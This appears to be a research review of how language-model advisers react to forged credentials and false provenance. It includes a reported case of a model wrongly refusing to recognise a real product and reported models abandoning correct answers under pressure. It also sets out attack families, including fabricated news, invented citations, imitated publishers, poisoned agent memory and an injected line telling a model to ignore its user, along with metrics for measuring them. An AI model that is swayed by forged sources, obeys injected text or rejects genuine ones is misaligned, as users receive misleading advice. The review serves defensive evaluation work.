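# Measuring how language-model advisers respond to forged source credentials and false provenance

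## What an adviser is told about its sources, and how that can be forged

People ask language models about symptoms, investments and legal disputes. The models base their answers partly on web pages, news articles, uploaded documents, stored notes, and what users say a doctor or broker told them. Most of this material comes with some account of its origin, such as an author's title or a newspaper's name, and that account may be false. Researchers test how models respond to false attributions by showing them the same claim attributed to different sources, a method psychologists first used on people.

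In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked a forecasting system built on a small open language model whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. After searching a news archive, the system put the chance at 15%. When five fabricated articles about reserve shortfalls and regulators' findings were added to the archive, the estimate rose to 95%. Tether stayed solvent. Every fabricated article had a headline, a date, a web address and a publisher, and in one version of the experiment the publisher was a major wire service such as Reuters. The publisher's name made no difference to these small models, whose estimates moved just as far when the source was an obscure blog. But nothing in the text would have shown them that Reuters had not written the article.

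A language model usually sees a source's credentials only as text. A patient in a hospital consulting room has evidence about the doctor that the doctor did not write, such as the building, the receptionist and the badge, while a model has only a line containing the word "cardiologist". Whoever wrote the medical claim could just as easily have written that word. Because the credential is part of the message, it becomes evidence only when something outside the message supports it. Lu and Zhang give signed news feeds and verified web domains as examples.

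*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that read images as well as text and found that they have expectations about how credible particular news brands are. The study is concerned with how someone could exploit these expectations to launder or suppress content. Other models can look things up with tools. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a made-up lookup task and a tool that returned the correct answer. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time.

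### Terms

An *adviser* is a language model that weighs information from sources and gives a user an answer, an estimate, a recommendation or an action. Developers encourage this use. Anthropic, for example, says its model Claude could be like a friend with the knowledge of a doctor, a lawyer and a financial advisor. A *source credential* is a stated reason to trust a source, such as a title, an institution, a publisher's name or a citation. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of text came from and what has happened to it since. Either is *forged* if it misrepresents who made a claim, where the claim came from or whether anyone checked it.

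A *genuine counterpart* is a test item that matches a forged one but has a real, trustworthy source. Tests need such items because an adviser that rejects everything will catch every forgery. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), another study of fake news in forecasting, models asked to check passages one at a time flagged 92–100% of the fabricated articles, but also 20–68% of the genuine passages that had appeared beside them.

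### Three questions about a source

Whether a source is who it claims to be, whether it is competent and honest, and whether a particular claim it makes is true are separate questions, and confirming one does not settle the others.

Suppose someone writes that smoking causes lung cancer and cites an invented paper in an invented journal. The claim is still true, so an adviser that rejects it along with the forged citation has made a mistake. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested for this mistake by pairing true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rates of all seven models tested by 3 to 22 percentage points.

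A source with a genuine credential can still make a false claim, as when a real cardiologist misremembers a dose. Similarly, before Lu and Zhang planted anything, their forecaster was badly wrong on questions where genuine news coverage suggested the wrong answer.

Khurana and colleagues count a citation as real if the publication exists. They take half of their citations from a different field than the claim, so a medical statement can cite a real law publication whose author never made that statement. By the definition above, that citation is a forged credential, even though a search for the title would find the publication.

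Competence also depends on the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants identical track records and varies whether they offer a natural or a spiritual cause for the same event. The study does not score it as an error if a good record counts for less on the spiritual explanation, since a record in one area may be weak evidence of competence in another.

### Seven attack families

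An attack family is a group of forgeries that work the same way. In all seven families, the forger supplies false text, but the families differ in where the forger can put that text and what would expose it.

To forge *claimed expertise*, a user only has to type the claim into the chat. For example, a user might write that, speaking as a specialist, the capital of Australia is Sydney. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) pressures models with similar wording. The forger can claim any title but cannot produce a licence that would survive a check, and has no control over the other documents the model reads. The title can still affect the model's answers. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models a full sequence of clinical evidence, then suggested the same wrong diagnosis, attributing it to either a clinician or a lay person. On one dermatology dataset, average final accuracy was 34.1% when the suggestion was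 attributed to a clinician and 61.0% when it was attributed to a lay person.

Deference to a claimed expert can look like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking, because the claimed expert is often the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) separated the two by locating and removing the internal signals behind each. Removing one signal mainly affected the model's response to the cue that produced it, so a model trained not to give in to users may still defer to a document marked "verified".

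With a *borrowed institution*, the forger attributes a claim to an organisation that never made it, such as "according to the Royal Horticultural Society, tulips flower in November". The forger can use any organisation's name but cannot publish on its website. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) attributes its misleading statements to the journal *Nature*. The institution need not exist. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made up all their sources, from the civil registry of a fictional town to random social media handles. Eleven of the 13 open models they tested still favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals.

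An *invented citation* points to a study, guideline or ruling that does not exist. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a simulated user disputes a model's medical answer and cites a recent study in a fake journal. A stronger version adds several unnamed experts and the guidelines of a fake organisation. A forger can format such a reference correctly, but it won't appear in a library database. Models can also invent citations without anyone intending a forgery. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health topics. Of the 176 citations, 35 were entirely fabricated, and 64 of the remaining 141 contained bibliographic errors. Those 64 are not invented citations, because a reference with an error such as a wrong page number still points to a real study.

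*Invented statistics* are the only kind of forgery that arithmetic can sometimes expose. For *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace conversations in which one source backs an estimate with impossible numbers. In one example, a study of 2,400 customers finds that 75% stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, but with a sample of that size it should be about 2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or roughly 3.5 points. If the forger had picked a plausible interval, nothing in the text would reveal the forgery.

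With an *imitated publisher*, unlike a borrowed institution, the forger puts the name in the label that a search system attaches to an article, such as "Reuters" above a report that a village fountain has reopened. Lu and Zhang specify that the attacker can publish text wherever a news crawler will collect it, including on sites that look like a wire service, but cannot change the search system, the model or its instructions, or see the user's queries. In an archive collected this way, the attacker fills in the publisher field.

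*False corroboration* makes one source look like several. A user reports that everyone they asked agrees, or three blogs with the same owner recommend the same brand of kettle. The forger can add as many sources as money and time allow, but cannot make them independent or delete what honest sources have published. Lu and Zhang had a model write their fake articles from eight editorial angles, including a breaking report, a wire brief and an expert roundtable, so that one fabrication could pass for coverage by several newsrooms. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one.

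An *altered provenance record* changes the history attached to a text. Bronder describes how this could happen without a forger. An AI agent guesses that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves the guess to its memory. Four days later, a new session asks about the customer, and the memory returns the guess with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like the result of a lookup. An attacker who can write to the memory could do the same on purpose, or change a field from "unchecked" to "checked". Neither change would add evidence for the claim or give the attacker access to logs kept elsewhere.

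Real forgeries often combine families of credentials, sometimes by accident. When the researchers behind *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) were preparing test documents, they specified only an institution as the source, but the model GLM-5 also invented an author, "Dr. Elena Rostova" of the "Global Financial Stability Research Institute". The researchers chose a different model to write the documents because the added name would have made it impossible to tell which credential had swayed a reader.

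### False evidence and hidden commands

These forgeries contain no instructions, unlike prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source takes effect as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the model to ignore its user and recommend a certain product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the problem to the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data inside current models' prompts. False evidence exploits the same weakness but needs a different remedy. An adviser loses little by ignoring every command in a web page, but it consults the page for its factual statements and so cannot reject them all. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) builds this difference into software outside the model. The software lets a less trusted source inform an answer,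 but not choose which action the system takes or override a more trusted source.

### What the tests borrow from research on people

Researchers who study source credibility measure how a speaker's perceived qualities change the effect of a message. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each group read the same articles, but some students saw them under a trusted name, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others under a distrusted one, such as *Pravda*. Some of the names were fictitious, including the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine", which closely resembles the name of a real journal. About 95% of the students rated it trustworthy.

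Students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. But their opinions shifted towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the article carried a trusted name, and in 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had vanished, with net shifts of roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people had stopped connecting the content with the source. This pattern is known as the sleeper effect, and later researchers have found it hard to reproduce.

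Many experiments on language models use this same design, with one text under several names, and share a weakness that Hovland and Weiss themselves pointed out. Without a neutral baseline, researchers can't tell whether the good name made the text more persuasive or the bad name made it less so. Schuster and colleagues add that baseline by first measuring how a model answers when neither claim has a source.

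The other borrowed idea is epistemic vigilance. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed. They contrast vigilance with blind trust and compare it to the way people in a crowd half watch where others are going, which lets everyone walk without fear. Vigilance can also be excessive. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, notes that a reader who checks everything an AI system produces ends up redoing the work the system was supposed to save.

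Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content. A good source must be both competent and benevolent, and the same source may be both on one occasion but not on another. In their example, you can trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging content means checking a claim against what one already believes. Some claims can be accepted or rejected no matter who makes them, such as a logical proof or the statement "I am mute" spoken aloud. When a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to revise either the belief or their trust in the source.

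Sperber and colleagues also argue that people who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to be truthful, because lies damage their reputation. Forgery removes this incentive, because a forger who writes under Reuters' name risks Reuters' reputation instead of their own. The reader then has to rely more on judging the content. Pradhan and Goley use the distinction between source and content to test whether models do this. Their impossible confidence interval comes from a source that looks respectable, so only checking the numbers reveals the problem. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) applies the idea of vigilance to arguments between models and users. Its simulated users claim authority or offer citations both when they are right and when they are wrong, so a model cannot do well by always giving in or never giving in.

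## How much weight a forgeable credential deserves

When a model reads that "a cardiologist recommends" some dose, it usually can't verify that a cardiologist did. If most people who claim the credential are honest, ignoring it discards useful information, but accepting it without question rewards anyone who lies. To judge an adviser's response, a tester has to know how much weight the credential deserved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate that weight.

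### Bayes' rule and a worked example

A credential is evidence for a claim only as far as it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. In symbols, with T for "the claim is true", C for "it comes with the credential" and a vertical bar for "given":

odds of T after seeing C = odds of T before × P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

If 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones carry the label "peer reviewed", the label triples the odds that a claim is true. If forgers then add it to false claims until 60% of those carry it too, the label no longer changes the odds, even though the genuine labels are as reliable as before.

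Now take some invented numbers for sources that answer yes-or-no questions. Genuine holders of a credential are right 90% of the time and forgers 20% of the time. If a share r of credentialed claims comes from forgers, an adviser with no other information should give such a claim this chance of being true:

0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r = 0.9 − 0.7r

An adviser that already doubts the claim should end up with a lower probability. If it gave the claim a 20% chance before reading the source, it should multiply its odds of 1 to 4 by (0.9 − 0.7r) / (0.1 + 0.7r).

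| Share forged (r) | Chance the claim is true, with no other information | Chance for an adviser that started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Near r = 0.57 the credential is no better than a coin toss, and beyond that it counts against the claim.

At r = 0.3 the doubtful adviser should move from 20% to 36%. A tester who knows that this credential is forged might record the movement as a failure. But the adviser saw the same text that a genuine holder would have written, and seven holders in ten are genuine, so it would have been wrong to stay at 20%. It would also have been wrong to switch answers. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) states that, on questions with two possible answers, an adviser should adopt a source's opposite answer only if the source's reliability exceeds the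 adviser's own confidence. The source's 0.69 is below the adviser's 0.80, so the adviser should keep its answer but be less confident in it.

Noor and Yang (2026) derive a general version in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Their reader judges a message by the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where σ is the probability of the message if the source is what it claims to be, ρ is the probability if it is not, and τ is the reader's trust. In the example above, τ is 1 − r. This reader is still Bayesian, but unlike a fully trusting reader, must consider how rare the message is. Noor and Yang mention an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. Suppose acquaintances in real trouble send such an email 1 time in 1,000, and those not in trouble 1 time in 10,000. If the sender is known to be genuine, the email raises the odds of real trouble tenfold. If 1% of senders are impostors, who ask for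 money 1 time in 10 whatever the truth, the odds rise only 1.8-fold. The same share of impostors would hardly matter for a message that genuine senders write often. A sender's name that deserves trust on routine messages may therefore deserve little on a surprising one.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small open models with a Bayesian benchmark. Each model answered four-option questions after reading a suggestion from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 361. The odds typically rose about 4.3-fold in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also shifted towards the suggestion when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance with four options, and even when it was zero. They still shifted slightly towards a suggestion from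 "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Uncertainty about forgery can't justify these responses, because the prompt described the source's reliability outright. Whether much larger models behave the same way is an open question.

### Refusing, checking and abstaining

Ignoring credentials entirely is also an error. At r = 0.3, 690 of 1,000 credentialed claims are true, and an adviser that ignores the credentials loses whatever information they carry. Yang and Yeung showed how training can produce such an adviser. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for resisting pressure and for updating on testimony, but the rewards did not depend on whether the testimony was reliable. When the reward for updating had no weight, the model rejected a source no better than chance 85% of the time and never accepted a reliable one. With the heaviest weight, it accepted the reliable source 97%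 of the time and never rejected the chance-level one. Before this training, it did both some of the time, at rates of 67% and 52%. A test with only unreliable sources would have given the top rank to the model trained with no weight on updating.

The companion paper, *Resist and Update* (2026), guards against this by using the same disagreement as both real evidence and mere pressure. A user contradicts the model, and the user's stated reliability determines which of the two the contradiction is. Because the questions come with exact probabilities, we can compute how much the model should update on each one.

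Advisers can often check a credential instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a check catches 80% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine items. Out of 1,000 claims at r = 0.3, 665 genuine and 60 forged ones pass. A claim that passes has an 84% chance of being true, up from 69% before the check. A claim that fails still has a 29% chance of being true, so a failed check is a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't refute it.

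Whether 0.84 is good enough depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the adviser should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It should therefore abstain unless it can run the check and the claim passes. Over the 1,000 claims, that yields about 610 right answers and 115 wrong ones, a net gain worth about 150 right answers. The check is worth running if the burden of each use is less than 0.15 of the benefit of a right answer. If there were no forgeries, the same check would only throw away good claims. *Verification Required* (2026) models persuasion where the receiver can check some claims by spending resources, and it also finds an incentive to check where checking adds most.

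Asking a question can serve as a check if forgers find it harder to answer than genuine holders do. An adviser might ask a user for the name of the guideline their doctor relied on, or for a copy of the letter. A test must allow for such replies, because one that scores only acceptance and rejection will count "please confirm this dose with a pharmacist" as giving in or as stubbornness, when it may be the best answer available. *Correction or Manipulation?* records hedges and refusals separately and does not count them as concessions.

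### Cheap talk

Most credentials an adviser sees are people's claims about themselves. Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. How much the listener can learn from such a message depends on what the speaker wants.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If she prefers the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. P(C | T) then equals P(C | not T), so by Bayes' rule Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

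Many real cases fall in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker with a limited reason to exaggerate can still convey some information, but only in broad categories. Wolitzky (2024) works through the mathematics in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The most she can credibly convey is whether it is above or below 0.3. If it is exactly 0.3, she wants Rayco to believe 0.4, which is midway between the averages of the lower group (0.15) and the upper group (0.65), so she gains nothing by misreporting her group. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even a two-group signal would not be credible.

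The same unverified claim can deserve different weight from different people, depending on their reasons to lie. Someone who forges a credential to sell a supplement wants to be believed whether or not the credential is true. A user who says "I'm a nurse" while asking about their own medication has more reason to be truthful, since a wrong answer would hurt them, unless the claim unlocks something the adviser would otherwise withhold. Farrell and Rabin note that treating all talk as meaningless is always logically consistent, but they call it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie.

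Listeners sometimes give a speaker more credence for saying something against their own interest, as when a manufacturer admits a fault in its product. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) endorses this in some circumstances, provided the attribution is genuine. A forger can also fabricate such an admission, which would harm the manufacturer rather than the forger.

A signal can also turn into cheap talk when technology makes it easier to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million applications on Freelancer.com, where a one-click tool for writing tailored cover letters appeared in April 2023. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers gave more weight to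 reputation scores based on past work, which are harder to fake. Although these applicants hadn't forged anything, forgery has the same effect on honest holders, whose credentials lose value as r rises.

### Authentic provenance does not make content true

Even if nobody could forge the record of where a text came from, an adviser who knew the source would still have to decide whether to believe it. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind a standard for recording the origin and editing history of media files, states that its records show whether provenance data is well formed and free from tampering, not whether it is "true". In an explainer, C2PA adds that the word "trusted" describes the signer.

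Models can treat proof of who made a claim as a reason to believe it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had AI agents choose between two software packages. The publisher of one package had falsely written in its description that development of the other had stopped. With no signature attached, one model chose that publisher's package in all 72 trials, and with a valid signature it did so in 69. In half of the signed trials, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published the package, but a publisher has no special knowledge of a competitor's plans. Other models ranged from never falling for the false claim to almost always falling for it.

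An authentic source can still contain data that someone has arranged to mislead. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) designed a system that issues credentials from private records. Software in protected hardware logs in to a user's account and fetches, for example, their purchase history. A language model uses the history to rate the user's expertise in electronics, and the hardware signs the rating. The signature guarantees that the data came from the named source and that the model ran as specified, but Breckenridge and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee the rating is correct.

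They define the remaining problem formally. An attacker starts from a real history x and looks for an altered history x′ that meets three conditions:

- the source could really return x′, so the attacker can add purchases but can't delete or invent them;
- the cost of getting from x to x′ is within a budget ε;
- the model's claim about x′ lies outside f\*(x′), the set of claims that would be correct for that history.

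The last condition uses the altered history, so purchases that would rightly change anyone's opinion of the buyer don't count as an attack.

To see how much this would cost, Breckenridge and colleagues simulated extra purchases on top of real Amazon histories averaging $550 in total. They measured error as the distance from the nearest of three leading models' ratings, on a scale that ran to 10 points. Without an attack, the average error was 0.45 points. Purchases worth $20 raised it to 1.24, and $100 raised it to 1.75. The search looked for error in any direction, so these figures don't show how far a buyer could push a rating upwards, and a better search might produce larger errors. An attacker who could write anything into the history could move the rating as far as they wanted for free, so authentication did make manipulation cost money, but not very much.

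### A definition of behavioural security

An adviser is *behaviourally secure* against an attack family if a credential of that kind changes its output no more than the credential's evidential value warrants, while genuine sources keep their influence. Researchers can test this by giving an adviser the same claim with and without the credential, then comparing the change in its output with the change warranted by Bayes' rule. They then repeat the test with genuine credentials. *BASIL* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, starting from the model's own earlier probability. This tests whether the model updates consistently, but a model with a badly mistaken starting probability could still pass.

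An adviser can meet the definition without telling apart two items that look identical. Its *discernment*, or how much more readily it accepts what deserves trust than what does not, has to come from a difference it can detect, such as a failed lookup or an impossible number. Without one, it can only adjust its *acceptance bias*, its overall readiness to accept. Some forgeries will therefore move even a secure adviser. At r = 0.3, the adviser that started at 20% should go to 36% whether the credential is forged or genuine.

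The definition leaves open how often genuine credential holders are right, how much harm a wrong answer does and, most importantly, who sets r. In an experiment, the designer sets it, sometimes without stating it. The simulated users in *Correction or Manipulation?* claim authority in the same words whether they are right or wrong, so the claim is worthless as evidence within that test. A model adapted to conversations in which most self-described doctors are doctors would do badly on that test but might still serve its real users well.

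In practice, the developer, the company that deploys the adviser or the user could each supply a value for r. Noor and Yang treat trust as subjective, so two advisers could disagree about r and both update correctly. But a poor value can make the calculation useless. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a Bayesian memory system on facts that changed over time, with some false reports mixed in. When the system assigned every source the same reliability, it scored 67.1, worse than the 73.5 from always believing the latest report. It scored 100 when the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy each source actually was.

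The value of r also changes with the weight advisers give credentials, because forgers have more to gain when that weight is greater. An average across the whole web is a poor guide to the risk for a user whom a forger has targeted. If nine in ten of the credentialed claims that reach that user are forged, even a claim that passes the check described above is true only 44% of the time.

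## How partial susceptibility is measured

Most tests of forged sources report an attack success rate, the share of forged items on which the adviser does what the forger wanted. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this rate to compare 13 language models that search the web and then make recommendations. They put pages promoting an invented product or service among real search results, and another language model judged whether each answer recommended it. Success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate is easy to understand, but it reduces every answer to yes or no and doesn't measure how the adviser treats honest sources.

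### What the attack success rate hides

An answer can move towards the forger's claim without adopting it. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored each answer from 0 (it matches a reference answer) to 1 (it recommends the planted product and drops the standard advice). An answer that lists the product as one hedged option gets about 0.5. They subtracted the same model's score on the same question with clean search results. Although the attack had a 0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model's score moved by at least 0.3 in 8 of 264 attacked cases.

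Some of those shifts may be ordinary variation between runs. Across all 13 models, attacks that hid text in a page's code rarely succeeded, yet 2.5–2.7% of the failed attacks still produced a shift that large. When the planted pages combined a fake authority with other pages citing it, the share was 15%, which is hard to explain by chance.

The subtraction matters because advisers also make mistakes when no sources are forged. With clean search results, 38 of 572 answers scored 0.5 or more, mainly on health questions where the reference answer was more cautious than current clinical guidelines. Without the subtraction, these scores would be wrongly attributed to forgery.

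A low success rate can also result from a model rejecting real information along with fake information. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. When they planted pages about a fake add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all 10 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But with no fake pages present, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the 10 cases, and in 8 it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were a legitimate option. GPT-5.4-mini did not make this mistake.

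### Lift over a baseline

The simplest improvement is to subtract what happens without the credential:

lift = P(forger's answer | claim with credential) − P(forger's answer | same claim without it)

The result depends on the baseline. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, a simulated user pressed models to give up answers that were correct. These are the shares of conversations in which three of the models did so:

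| Model | User claims expertise | User simply disagrees | User says "Please double-check your answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 55.3% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0% | 74.0% | 21.3% |

Ministral abandoned about a fifth of its correct answers when the user merely asked it to look again. That request names no other answer and offers no reason, so it serves as a control for how often reconsidering alone changes the answer. When the user claimed expertise, Ministral abandoned correct answers 41 percentage points more often than in this control, but 12 points less often than under plain disagreement, so the claim added nothing to the effect of being contradicted. For DeepSeek, claimed expertise added 27 points over plain disagreement. Plain disagreement is an imperfect baseline, because in some of those conversations the user also claimed to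 be a student, a manager or a government regulator.

A tester who counts any change of answer as a success needs a similar control for randomness. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, fed false news to AI agents that trade shares and counted an attack as successful if the agent's order changed. They first reran the agent 150 times without false news, and its order never changed. But this criterion can give a misleading success rate of 0%. An agent that already owned a stock was going to sell it anyway, so no attack changed its order. Wang and Saxena treat that 0% as a lower bound rather than as evidence of robustness. The criterion also counts changes the attacker did not want. In the experiments where each attack had an intended direction, 474 of 543 changed orders matched that direction exactly.

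Lift can only be small when the baseline is high. If an adviser accepts a claim 95% of the time without a credential, adding one can raise acceptance by at most 5 percentage points, however much weight the adviser gives it.

### Shift in answer probability

Before a language model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol. A credential can change those probabilities without changing the answer that the user sees. Schuster and colleagues measure this with two conflicting statements, labelled A and B:

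shift = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Testers show each pair of options in both orders and average the results, because models often favour whichever option comes first, regardless of content. Suppose that without sources a model gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. When A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the probabilities rise to 0.85 and 0.65. The shifts are 0.15 and 0.25, for an average of 0.20. If the tester had used only the first order and recorded only which option the model chose, the answer would have been A both times and the sources would have seemed to make no difference.

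The average probability in this example rises from 0.55 to 0.75, which multiplies the odds of A by about 2.5. Researchers can compare this factor with the one that Bayes' rule would warrant. The raw difference in probability is less suitable because moving from 0.50 to 0.59 takes much weaker evidence than moving from 0.90 to 0.99.

The method only works if the model's developer or host reveals the probabilities, and many commercial services do not. It is also awkward to use with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning may already have determined the answer. Both statements gain a source at once, so researchers can't tell from the shift whether the model trusts the agency or distrusts the social media user.

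### Source weight

When the answer is a number, the tester can measure how far one source pulled it. Research on human advice uses a measure called weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's figure and revises, and the weight is the share of the distance towards the adviser's figure that the person moved. Pradhan and Goley adapted it for a model that reads several sources at once, with the other sources' average in place of the person's first estimate:

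source weight = (estimate − others' mean) / (source's value − others' mean)

In one of their examples, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst says 49% and backs it with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious, then settled on "around 52–55%". Taking the midpoint:

(53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 = 0.86

The model questioned the evidence for a figure, then moved its answer 86% of the way to that figure. A judge who read only the model's reasoning might have recorded healthy scepticism.

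The right weight for a source can be above 0. If three sources give a figure of 82 and one gives 49, and all four deserve equal trust, the best simple estimate is their average, 73.75. That average gives the lone source a weight of 0.25, so only the excess over 0.25 would suggest too much trust.

The measure becomes unstable when the sources nearly agree. If the source gives 80 and the others give 82, rounding an estimate from 81.4 to 81 raises the weight from 0.3 to 0.5. Averages can also mislead, since a mean weight of 0.5 may come from estimates that were all halfway between the two values or from an even mixture of full acceptance and full rejection.

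Merely mentioning a number can also pull an estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the source with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 7–36% when that source made a bare claim. Anchoring therefore can't be the whole explanation.

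The weight a model gives a forgery is hard to interpret without the weight it gives the genuine counterpart. Claude Opus 4.5 gave impossible statistics a weight of 0.67 and valid ones 0.68. After the researchers supplied a checklist of the exact errors to look for, the weights fell by 0.39 and 0.18. Pradhan and Goley count this as general scepticism because trust in the valid statistics fell too. But the gap between the two weights grew from 0.01 to 0.22, so the model had also become better at telling them apart, although it gave honest sources considerably less weight than before.

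### Signal detection

Signal detection theory measures an adviser's discernment separately from its acceptance bias. It assumes that the adviser gives each item an internal score for trustworthiness and accepts the item if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores follow one bell curve for items that deserve trust and another for items that do not. Discernment, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, c, is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between those centres. It is positive when the adviser tends to reject items and negative when it tends to accept them.

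Let H be the acceptance rate when trust is deserved and F the rate when it is not. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Consider two invented models with the same attack success rate:

| Model | Accepts genuine items (H) | Accepts forgeries (F) | d' | c |
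|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 30% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.76 |

Both are fooled equally often, but the suspicious model also turns away 70% of the honest sources.

Success rates can also differ widely when discernment is similar. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave up a correct answer in 2.8% of conversations when the user simply disagreed and in 21.3% when the user kept repeating the demand. Its d' barely changed (1.63 and 1.72), because repetition also made it more likely to accept valid corrections, but c fell from 1.08 to −0.07.

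The formulas break down at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. An adviser that accepts none of 150 forgeries then gets a rate of 0.33%, and one that accepts none of 15 gets 3.1%. If both accept half of the genuine items, their d' values are 2.7 and 1.9, although neither accepted a forgery. Near 100%, the estimates become too uncertain to use. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to claimed expertise 97.3% of the time when the user was wrong and 98.6% when the user was right. Its d' was 0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.91.

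A high d' may also reflect knowledge of the subject rather than judgement about sources. *Correction or Manipulation?* calculates H from questions the model first got wrong and F from questions it first got right. These sets may differ in difficulty, and a model that rechecks its work may spot its own errors. DeepSeek had a d' of 1.57 when the user only asked it to double-check, with no source to judge. The calculation also assumes that impressions vary equally for both kinds of item, an assumption the study did not test.

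If an adviser gives ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, testers can use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the adviser rates a random trustworthy item above a random untrustworthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the balanced model above would score 0.92 and the suspicious one 0.63. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used AUC and c to study how models rate news-like text. Adding an unrelated message to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B raised c by about 0.3 but changed AUC by less than 0.005, so the model became more suspicious while its ability to tell trustworthy items from untrustworthy ones barely changed.

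That experiment also shows how much these measures depend on correct labels. Kanaan and colleagues asked language models to write misleading stories, but human annotators who checked 150 of them found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false. The researchers therefore interpret the scores as separating two kinds of text rather than detecting falsehoods.

### Attack success at a fixed false-alarm rate

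A tester can compare defences fairly by setting each one to block the same share of real items, say 5%, and counting how many forgeries get through. Wang and Saxena call for this kind of reporting in finance. In this report, a false alarm is a real item that a defence blocks, although papers on signal detection often use the term for accepting a forgery.

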